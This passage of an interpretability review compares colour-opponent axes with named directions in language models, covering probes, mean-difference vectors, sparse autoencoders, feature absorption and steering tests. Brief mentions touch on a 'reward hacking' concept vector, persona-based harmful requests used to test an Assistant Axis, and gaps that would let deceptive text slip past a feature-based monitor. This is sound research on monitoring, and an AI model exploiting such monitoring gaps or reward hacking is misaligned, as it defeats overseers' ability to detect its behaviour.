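An axis can predict a concept well without matching it. Suppose, as an idealisation, that unique yellow is at 310 degrees in the cone-opponent plane and the other red–green null, unique blue, is exactly opposite, at 130 degrees. Measured unique blues average somewhat more than 130 degrees, but a straight null is a reasonable simplification because *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* fitted separate cone weights to unique yellow and unique blue and found them very similar.

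With these nulls, an ideal red–green mechanism responds in proportion to cos(θ − 40°), where θ is the hue angle. L−M responds in proportion to cos θ, so its nulls are at 90 and 270 degrees. Going round the circle:

| Hue angles | Width | Appearance | Sign of L−M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310° through 0° to 90° | 140° | Reddish | + |
| 90° to 130° | 40° | Reddish | − |
| 130° to 270° | 140° | Greenish | − |
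| 270° to 310° | 40° | Greenish | + |

The sign of L−M matches whether a hue looks reddish or greenish for 280 of the 360 degrees, or 78 per cent of evenly spaced hues. The correlation between the L−M and red-green responses is cos 40°, or 0.77. But the hue at which L−M is zero is 40 degrees away from unique yellow.

Moving the threshold doesn't help. If we count a colour as reddish only when its L−M response is above 64 per cent of the maximum, the boundary falls exactly on unique yellow. But the other boundary moves to 50 degrees, which is 80 degrees from where it should be, and the overall agreement is still 78 per cent.

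The score also depends heavily on which colours the experimenter chooses. For hues within 50 degrees of the ideal mechanism's two extremes, at 40 and 220 degrees, L−M gives the right sign every time. For hues within 40 degrees of the true nulls, it is right only half the time, which is chance. An experiment that uses only good reds and good greens can therefore give the wrong axis a perfect score.

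An axis that is off by d degrees gives the right sign for a fraction 1 − d/180 of evenly spaced hues, so an axis with 90 per cent agreement could still be off by 18 degrees.

### Six tests for a name

If an axis is the red–green concept, it should pass all of these tests:

| Test | What a red–green axis should do | How L−M does |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Respond to redness and greenness, and to little else | The cells that carry it also respond to black–white edges |
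| Position of the null | Give zero for colours that look neither red nor green | Misses unique yellow by about 40 degrees |
| Position of the extremes | Respond most to the purest red and green | Fits red, but the other end looks blue-green |
| Effect of intervention | Change how red or green things look when its response changes | Reduced sensitivity to L−M makes a pure yellow look greenish |
| Use by later stages | Supply the number that later stages treat as red versus green | The cortex mixes it with S-cone signals |
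| Stability | Keep its meaning across contexts and people | People's unique yellows vary far more than their L−M axes |

These tests overlap with criteria that neuroscientists use for any representation. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes codes by whether they are sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other things and functional. It also holds that a model of a code should state which feature value each activity pattern represents. For an opponent axis, this includes which colours belong at zero and at the two extremes.

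The tests of intervention and use are easy to confuse. L−M passes the test of intervention because it contributes to the red–green judgement, even if S-cone signals contribute too. To pass the test of use, it must supply the final red–green value, not just one of the inputs used to calculate it.

Stability requires care because the weights may have to change for the concept to stay the same. *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* tested 185 people aged 18 to 75. The lens of the eye yellows with age and lets less short-wavelength light through to the cones. In the dark, however, older people chose much the same unique hues as younger ones. Their visual systems must have compensated, so a fixed weighting of the signals in their cones could not have matched their hues throughout life. (Under simulated daylight, unique green did shift slightly with age.)

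The stimulus that people match to a named concept also changes in some conditions. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* found that people needed a longer wavelength for unique yellow when the light was very small or brief. A test of the null should therefore compare the axis with the person's judgement under the same conditions.

We also shouldn't expect an axis to match a concept more closely than people match one another. Webster and colleagues' 51 observers placed unique yellow over a range of about 40 degrees, so a difference of a few degrees from their average would be little evidence of a mismatch. But the null of L−M lies outside that range.

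### When a rough match is enough

Showing that a concept can be decoded from neural activity is weaker than showing that a neural axis is that concept, but it is still useful. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that if a linear decoder succeeds, a single downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the same information. Successful linear decoding is therefore evidence about the format of the information as well as its presence.

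If a decoder is sufficiently complex, its success is much weaker evidence of what the system it reads from represents. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of object identity, which a complicated enough decoder could read from the retina. The rest of the brain is such a decoder, but that doesn't make the retina a system for recognising objects.

For some purposes, though, the match doesn't have to be exact. L−M would be good enough for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because its errors fall on other hues. Doctors still call the most common inherited form of colour blindness "red–green", although it comes from missing or altered L or M cones. The name helps readers predict that people with the condition may confuse reds with greens, but it is less helpful for predicting that they may also confuse blue with purple. They may do so because those two colours differ substantially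 in L−M.

Similarly, a probe can flag false statements without using the same features as the network, as long as new statements resemble those in the probe's training data. Using the probe to decide what to change in the network is riskier. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for truth into features from a sparse autoencoder and removed different sets of them. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features whose directions were closest to the probe's.

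The best direction therefore depends on the task. The data for Emneby and colleagues' small network included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so the ordinary probe's accuracy on them didn't depend on which sequences were sampled. That probe is the better choice for only reading the network's estimates for those sequences, but the penalised probe is better for changing them.

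## How a direction in a neural network gets a name

One layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be combined into unlimited different weighted sums. Researchers mainly use three methods to pick out one sum, or direction, and name it something like "honesty". They can collect honest and dishonest texts and subtract the average activity for one group from the average for the other. They can train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Or they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for recurring directions, and then work out what each one responds to.

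### The linear representation hypothesis

All three methods assume that concepts correspond to directions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give a formal version of this assumption. For a layer's activity h:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each z is the amount of that feature in the current input. The hypothesis adds the conditions that there are many more directions than units, that the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that only a few of the amounts are nonzero for any one input. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if each feature must be readable with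 only a weighted sum.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out the best case for the hypothesis. Networks consist largely of weighted sums, so later layers can easily use a feature that lies along a direction. Researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and whether a model will refuse a request, and changing activity along them reliably changes the model's behaviour. The paper calls the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, almost certainly false for current language models.

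The weak version is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that it is hard to refute, because success with one feature implies nothing about the next. They cite word vectors that solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test ("man is to king as woman is to what?") but under 30 per cent in a larger one. A claim about a linear representation therefore needs to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the texts.

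### Subtracting averages

Here is an invented layer with only two units, and its activity for four texts:

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, informal | 4 | 3 |
| Warm, formal | 2 | 1 |
| Cold, informal | 2 | 3 |
| Cold, formal | 0 | 1 |

The mean-difference vector for warmth is:

v = average for warm texts − average for cold texts = (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0)

This is exactly what warmth adds to the activity in the example. Adding (2, 0) to the activity for the cold, formal text gives (2, 1), the activity for the warm, formal text.

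The result depends on which texts someone collects. In this example, informality adds (2, 2). Someone who collected only warm, informal texts and cold, formal ones would get (4, 3) − (0, 1) = (4, 2), which is warmth and informality added together. They would still call it "warmth" because that is what they set out to find.

### Training a probe

A common kind of probe turns a weighted sum into a probability:

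probability that the text is warm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels. In the example, w = (2, −2) and b = 0 work well. The weighted sum is 2 for both warm texts and −2 for both cold ones, which gives probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent.

The probe's weights are 45 degrees away from the mean-difference vector, although both come from the same four texts and have the same name. The probe subtracts unit 2 to cancel the effect of informality. Projecting onto (2, 0) doesn't cancel it, so it can't separate the warm, formal text from the cold, informal one, which both have a 2 on unit 1. But the probe's weights would be a poor choice for steering, because adding (2, −2) to the cold, formal text gives (2, −1), which doesn't match any of the texts. This is a small example of Yao and colleagues' distinction between weights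 used to read a quantity and a change that someone adds to the activity.

### Letting an SAE choose

An SAE receives the activity x and no labels. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes its two steps as:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first turns the activity x into a long list of feature values f. The function σ is often rectification, which replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as x̂ by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training reduces the gap between x and x̂ while keeping few features active, for example by penalising the sum of the values in f.

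An SAE with two features could perfectly rebuild the activity for the four texts. One feature would be active for both warm texts, and the other for both informal ones. The warmth feature would read the activity using weights in the direction (1, −1), like the probe, and rebuild it using the direction (1, 0), like the mean difference.

However, an SAE with three features could have a lower penalty. Measured from the cold, formal text, the warm, informal one lies at (4, 2). Reaching it takes 2 units of warmth and 2.83 of informality, or 4.83 in total, while a third feature pointing straight at it needs only 4.47. The penalty therefore favours a separate feature for texts that are both warm and informal, which leaves the original warmth feature inactive on them. Someone who looked at the texts that activate these features might call one "courtesy" and another "affection". Both names would be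 reasonable, but the SAE would no longer have a feature for warmth.

SAEs for large models have up to millions of features, too many for people to name by hand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* quotes Cunningham and colleagues' description of the usual automatic procedure. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. It then predicts, from that description alone, how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

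This score tests the claim about response. It gives little information about position, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. The procedure also does not measure the feature's effect on the model's output.

### Before or after the search

| Method | What researchers choose first | When the name comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Texts that show the concept, and texts for comparison | Before the search |
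| Probe | A label for every text | Before the search |
| SAE | The number of features and the penalty | After the search |

When researchers choose the name first, the method returns a direction whether or not the network represents the named concept. Splitting a set of stories at random and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's would also give a vector. Evidence that the name fits has to come from testing the direction on new texts.

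When the name comes last, it doesn't influence the direction, but someone still has to find a word for what the SAE produced. LGN cells got Hering's names this way, after De Valois and colleagues recorded their responses. Hue cancellation is closer to the first two methods, since the experimenter names red, green, yellow and blue before measuring anything.

### A thousand concepts from two million stories

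*From Stories to Features* uses mean differences for 1,036 concepts, a number that would once have required too much writing. For each concept, the team chose an opposite and drafted a description of the contrast, usually one sentence long, with help from language models. For instance, the description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system.

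Two language models then wrote the stories in pairs with the same characters and situation, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. Five languages, ten genres, ten situations and two writers gave 1,000 stories for each side of a concept, or 2,072,000 across all concepts, for about $500. The team ran them through six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, averaged each story's activity after its first 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and subtracted one side's average from the other's.

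The shared situations are meant to prevent the kind of mixture that informality caused in the toy example. The named opposite also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues had built each emotion vector by comparing one emotion with the average of all the others. *From Stories to Features* objects that most of the others are negative, so a "calm" vector built this way largely measures pleasant against unpleasant feelings rather than calm against anxiety.

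The vectors separated new stories from the same collection very well, but this turned out to be a much easier test than finding a stable direction. The team measured separation by the chance that a random story showing the concept scores higher than a random story showing its opposite, where 50 per cent is guessing:

| Stories for each side | Correct ordering of new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
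|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81–93% | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 98.5–99.7% | 0.91–0.93 |

The ranges cover the typical concept in three models. With eight stories, two vectors for the same concept could be more than 60 degrees apart and still both sort the stories well. As with L−M and redness, a vector can score well even when its direction is far off. With 500 stories for each side, the cosine between the two vectors reached 0.994, so the full set of stories gives almost the same direction each time.

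A repeatable direction could still reflect particular words. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. For a typical concept, a program that only counted words and word pairs ordered the English stories correctly 98.6 per cent of the time. The team took ten concepts, replaced the 60 most telling words for each with neutral nouns such as "thing", and calculated the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for a concept about pushing utilitarian choices. Most of these vectors don't depend on a few giveaway words, though subtler differences in wording could remain.

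### Detecting and steering the concepts

To test the vectors on real text, the team searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from the web. For each side of each concept, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each collection and asked another language model whether the marked words expressed the concept. It accepted about half of the texts. Every concept had at least one accepted example in every model, and about 99 per cent had 16 or more.

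This is good evidence that high values often go with the named concept. It doesn't show how many examples the vectors missed and can't show where neutral texts fall. The team ranked texts separately for each concept, so adding the same amount to all of a concept's scores wouldn't have changed which texts were selected. When they compared several concepts in later experiments, they first rescaled the scores, because different concepts could have different centres. A score of zero on "warmth versus coldness" therefore doesn't necessarily mean a text is neither warm nor cold.

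To test steering, the team wrote neutral prompts for 1,035 of the pairs and added each vector, or its reverse, while the model answered. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. The team combined the three ratings using the harmonic mean, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average, so ratings of 1, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.2.

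At the best layer and strength, the average was between 1.18 and 1.27 in the three models. The vectors can therefore push answers towards their concepts, but this often makes the answers worse. When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards the opposites at the highest strength, almost half of its answers became repetitive.

### When two names are 19 degrees apart

In Qwen3-8B, the vector for "warmth versus coldness" has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for "empathy versus indifference", an angle of about 19 degrees. Its cosine with the vector for a typical other concept is 0.163, an angle of about 81 degrees.

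If both vectors have length 1, we can split warmth into two parts:

warmth = 0.943 × empathy + 0.333 × something at right angles to empathy

Adding the warmth vector to the model's activity therefore adds nearly as much empathy as adding the empathy vector itself. If the answers become kinder, either name would explain the result. The two would also usually agree as detectors. For activity spread equally in all directions around zero, they would have the same sign 89 per cent of the time. (Real activity is not spread so evenly, and the angle depends on how one scales the units, just as hue angles depend on the scale of the cone-opponent axes.)

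The team built each concept's vector from separate halves of its stories and found that, for every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. So the warmth and empathy stories differ in a repeatable way, and their vectors aren't just two noisy copies of one direction. But this doesn't show that the model represents warmth and empathy as separate quantities, because two sets of stories with slightly different themes would give the same result.

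The warmth and empathy vectors should overlap somewhat, since warm people in stories are usually empathetic too. A better test would use stories that separate the two traits, such as one about a brusque doctor who understands exactly how a patient feels and one about a charming host who doesn't care. If the warmth vector were more active for the host and the empathy vector more active for the doctor, both names would be better supported.

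The other vectors overlap too. Four directions account for half of the variation among the 1,036 vectors in Qwen3-8B, and six account for 64 per cent. The team found these six directions first, then named them by looking at the concepts at either end of each. They called the largest "valence", meaning good versus bad. Some of the success of "warmth" may therefore come from a general preference for pleasant things.

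### Naming the Assistant from both sides

Lu and colleagues combined the two orders of naming. They first ran principal component analysis on the characters, which gave them a main direction with no name. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The model's usual persona was close to the evaluator end, which suggested the name "Assistant". They then calculated the Assistant Axis by subtraction, with the name already in mind.

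They repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. The main direction now ran from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to others such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". Because roles and traits gave similar results, the finding is less likely to depend on the particular list of characters.

To test the name, Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis. They measured how readily a model gave up its identity as an AI when told to play a role such as lawyer or researcher, and how often it gave in to harmful requests that relied on assigning it a persona. The second test is more independent because they calculated the axis from answers in which the model fully took on a role without mentioning that it was an AI. The first test therefore partly checks whether steering reproduces the behaviour used to define the axis.

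Neither test can identify the exact direction. In the middle layer, the subtracted axis and the main component had a cosine above 0.71 in all three models, so the angle between them could be almost 45 degrees. Yet Lu and colleagues found the two equally effective for their interventions. Successful steering shows that a direction overlaps enough with whatever produces the effect, but a fairly different direction may also overlap enough.

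### One pass instead of many

An SAE has nearly the same objective as the sparse-coding model that arrived at the unique hues. Both rebuild their input from a few directions and penalise the total amount used. To find how much of each direction to use, Belsten and colleagues adjusted the hue units repeatedly for each colour until they settled, whereas an SAE calculates all of its features in a single pass.

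In the colour model, red and green excluded each other only with the repeated adjustment, not with a single projection and rectification. An SAE has more freedom than that simple projection, because it learns its reading weights separately from its directions. But this doesn't remove the problem. Take the four invented hue directions from the earlier example, and write S' for S−(L+M). The correct amount of red is:

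- (L−M) + 1.33S' for colours between red and blue
- (L−M) + 0.75S' for colours between red and yellow

One set of weights can't give both. With the second set, a purple made of one unit of red and one of blue would register only 0.65 units of red.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinearity can't recover the correct amount of each feature for every input, even when a slower method could. Their proof applies when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. They also found that more complex encoders gave more interpretable features in GPT-2, an early language model.

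The colour model suggests that when two SAE features are active together, the overlap may come from the SAE's shortcut rather than from the network combining two concepts. This is an inference, and no one has shown it for language models. Researchers should check whether the pattern survives a more careful calculation of the amounts before claiming that two named features do or don't exclude each other.

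But a better calculation may not improve the names much. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), replacing the single pass with a separate search for each input barely helped to recover the true features, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a method that changes both the calculation and how the directions are learned. Its accuracy was 78.9 per cent, slightly above the 77.4 per cent of a strong standard SAE.

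The directions themselves can also change from one training run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data might produce different concepts. A label may then describe a feature that exists in only one of the two runs.

A standard SAE for images treats each small patch of an image separately, just as the colour model treats each pixel separately. Mencattini and colleagues found that this can split a concept across several features, which each cover part of one object and leave holes in it. They added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to use the same features. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery of the concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

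## What happens when the names of directions are tested

The name of an SAE feature usually describes the texts that activate it. Such a name can be accurate and still mislead people about the feature's effect, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke but produces noise. People nevertheless use the name to predict the effect, and expect a model to write about coffee if they strengthen its "coffee" feature.

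### What activates a unit and what the unit does

An early test of such names looked at single units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Steven Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 of these units. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 units for which predicted and real activity had a correlation of at least 0.8.

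The first test measured selectivity. The units responded to 64 per cent of the words their descriptions covered. A unit described as "color-related words", for example, did not respond to "magenta". The descriptions covered 50 per cent of the words the units responded to.

Such descriptions could still score well because each score came from only ten passages, five that activated the unit strongly and five random ones. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001". Few random passages contain "2001", so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

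Huang and colleagues then tested whether changing the units' values changed the model's output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain units represent the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team made similar swaps in groups of units whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, choosing units by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing units whose activity closely followed the relevant words worked much better.

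The team found no single unit that could change an answer on its own. Part of the failure may therefore come from using single units, which SAEs are meant to improve on.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied 6,800 SAE features from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each feature, they compared its direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word, and listed the 20 closest words. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and calculated:

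output score = change in [(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability]

The rank and probability are those of the listed word that the model ranks highest.

A feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

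A feature with a low input score can still respond to something recognisable. For example, a feature that is active on "her" and makes "hair" more likely as the next word would have an input score of zero, because "her" isn't on its list of promoted words. The result shows that the words that activate a feature usually differ from the words it promotes, though either set could still deserve a name.

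Knowing the output score does help with steering. Arad and colleagues tested features from two layers on an outside benchmark, which rates answers from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other. (The nearly threefold improvement they report on this benchmark is relative to an earlier team's lower scores.)

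### Naming features by their effects

If the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to steering with it, we could name the feature after its effect on the model's output instead. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found the words that each feature makes more likely and asked a language model to describe them. They found these words in two ways, from the feature's direction and by strengthening the feature.

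Researchers tested each description by generating text while strengthening the feature, and more text while strengthening two other features. A language model then had to pick the text that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating texts led to the right choice 49.2 per cent of the time. Descriptions based on the feature's effects did so 56.5 or 54.9 per cent of the time, depending on the method, but were worse than those based on activating texts at predicting what would activate the feature.

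Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests. One feature was active in texts about business competition and promoted words about war. Only the two facts together suggest the phrases "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
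| Similar | 41% |
| The description of effects is more general | 23% |
| Each describes a different part of a larger idea | 23% |
| Unrelated | 13% |

The comparison included only features for which both descriptions had passed their tests. Agreement could be lower among all features, because a description that fails its test is less likely to match the other one.

The scores that researchers use to choose features can also mislead them about the features' effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a coefficient that was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. The coefficient had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of feature–task pairs, depending on the setting, and an error rate of 50 per cent is no better than chance.

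### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines SAE features from Llama 3.1. An automatic procedure had named one of them "references to coffee". The feature was also active on "coffin", because the model splits both words into pieces and the first piece of each is "coff".

The researchers suppressed this feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered one used words such as "casket". This result agreed with the feature's activations, and both were inconsistent with the name "coffee". "Words beginning with coff" would be a good name for this feature. Coffee is a much more common subject than coffins, so "coffee" could easily look right in an ordinary sample of texts. Similarly, L−M looks like a red–green axis to an experimenter who tests only good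 reds and good greens.

Other names also failed the selectivity test. A feature named "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. A feature named "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but was active on "cup of poison".

Similar names didn't reliably distinguish features. One layer had five features with names related to coffee, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". The researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each name. Only two of the five lists activated the intended feature more than they activated the other four features.

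These are hand-picked cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often names fail. But they show that a plausible name isn't enough reason to choose a feature for a particular job.

### A feature that goes silent

A topic can have several features because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letters of words, because spelling leaves no doubt about the right answer. In one SAE, words starting with L had two easily named features, one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l.

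The same study describes a more serious problem called feature absorption. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

The model could still spell "short", so the researchers looked for where it represented the first letter. They trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature pointed only slightly in this direction, about a fifth as much as the main S feature did. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it contributed about as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature usually did.

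Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the feature had no significant effect. The model had therefore been using the S information inside the "short" feature. This is good evidence for the test of use, because the researchers removed activity that the model had produced itself.

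The SAE's penalty explains the missing activity, as it did for the texts that were both warm and informal. The penalty is smaller for one "short" feature that also contains "starts with S" than for two separate features, so the "starts with S" feature can stay at zero.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they appeared independently, but when one could appear only alongside another, it absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one. They also found absorption in every real language model SAE they tested, and changing the size or the penalty didn't remove it.

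In absorption, a feature is zero for some inputs that have the property it is named for. A "starts with S" feature should be zero only for words that start with another letter, but it is also zero for "short." Anyone can find these exceptions with a dictionary. If a "deception" feature had similar gaps, a monitor that relied on it would miss some deceptive texts, and finding the gaps would require a reliable list of such texts.

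*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a feature can point in exactly the right direction and still fail to activate when the concept is present. Comparing directions wouldn't reveal this failure.

### Clear names and strong effects in a vision model

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how interpretable and how steerable 65,536 features were. The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. An automatic tool matched each feature's activity across many images to the closest of 1,197 concepts, and the closeness of the match was the feature's interpretability score.

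For steerability, the team gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to answer questions about pictures. They set one feature to a fixed value and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. The closer this word was in meaning to the feature's name, the higher the score. Dividing the features at the average of each score gave four groups:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
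|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |

About a fifth of the features had clear names but little of the expected effect, and a quarter had an effect but no clear meaning. The exact shares depend on the cutoff. The team used the average, which is not a natural boundary between good and bad.

Of the features with high interpretability, 49 per cent also had high steerability, compared with 41 per cent of those with low interpretability. Knowing that a name fits a feature's activity is therefore little help in predicting whether the feature will have the named effect.

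The steerability score also misses effects that don't match a feature's name. If a feature named "dog" reliably made LLaVA answer "park", it would get a low score despite its strong effect. Some of the features in the 19.87 per cent may have effects that need a different name.

The SAE had no feature for some concepts that people might want. Its features covered 96.3 per cent of the 1,197 concepts, but only 55.3 per cent of a list of 7,827 concepts related to the images used in training.

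Kulkarni and colleagues removed the features with the lowest combined scores and trained new ones to match a list of chosen concepts. This raised interpretability by an average of 32.1 per cent and steerability by 14.5 per cent. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the training rewarded both properties. As with a probe, researchers choose the name before they find the feature, so each new feature still needs testing on other material.

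### One feature at several strengths

Most steering tests use a single strength, but the result can depend on the strength chosen. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a "tennis" feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose testing features at several strengths, alone and in combination, and comparing them with random directions. They worked with three fairly small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

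One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was active when the model wrote that it was an AI without thoughts or feelings. The researchers asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added the feature's direction to one layer at strengths from −1,000 to +1,000. For comparison, the layer's usual activity had an average length of about 1,577. Each row of the table summarises 96 answers:

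| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer both when the feature was suppressed and when it was strengthened. If the feature produced disclaimers, only suppressing it should have made them rarer. At +500, a contemplative voice replaced many of them. Asked whether it was sentient, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred.

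The change of subject is clear, but only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. At +1,000 none were, so the absence of disclaimers there could reflect a broken model. A common automatic check for repeated words and very short answers found no problem at +500, because the model was repeating whole phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen detected the repetition by measuring how varied the vocabulary was.

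The original label may also have poorly described what activates the feature. Two language models independently labelled the four answers that activated it most, and both labels described introspective reflection without mentioning disclaimers. "Introspective reflection" predicts the contemplative voice fairly well. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from a poor label, which better labelling could have avoided without any steering.

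A Gemma feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" with comparisons to humans gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, while the share written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The text remained as varied as usual, and 88.9 per cent of answers were free of heavy repetition. The label gives reason to expect fewer disclaimers, but not the switch to "we". Nor did "we" simply replace the disclaimers, since every answer that still had a disclaimer also used "we".

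Two other Qwen features helped separate a real change in behaviour from breakdown. As the strength of a feature for humans creating art increased from −1,000 to +500, the share of answers with philosophical words rose from 0 to 98.6 per cent. One expects this steady response from an axis, but counting philosophical words is only an indirect test of a name about art. The effect of a feature for metaphysical questions seemed to reverse at +1,000, but 88.9 per cent of the answers at that strength were broken.

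The researchers then screened all 50 of their top-ranked Qwen features for further coherent switches. Their rule flagged one, but its answers were repeated words separated by commas, so they found no further clean case. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, because it looked for a fall in the words typical of a feature's usual texts, and the disclaimer feature's typical words had become more common. Strong steering also made Qwen's text generally repetitive. The screen therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels would fail in a model that stayed coherent.

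### Three features and a random push

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features with labels for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of them at −500, the model still gave intact instructions for making tomato soup and changing a tyre. With all three suppressed together, some answers were still laid out like a recipe but were filled with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

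Any large enough disturbance might do this, so the researchers compared it with pushes in random directions. The three directions add up to a vector 1.91 units long, so a strength of −500 makes a total push of about 955. For comparison, the researchers pushed the same layer by 1,000 in each of 50 random directions. Both kinds of push made the layer's activity vector about one and a half times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees. They also suppressed the philosophy feature alone by 1,000 and tried five other sets of three features with a matching total push.

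| What the researchers changed | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The codes depend on which features the researchers suppressed, not on the size of the push. Suppressing the other sets of features often damaged the text in different ways, and one set caused obvious breakdown in 54.2 per cent of answers.

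None of the three names suggests a role in writing recipes, so this is evidence against the features being selective for the concepts they are named after. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the features jointly help the model fill a text with sensible content. That is a broad conclusion to draw from seven answers, six of which came from the soup and tyre prompts.

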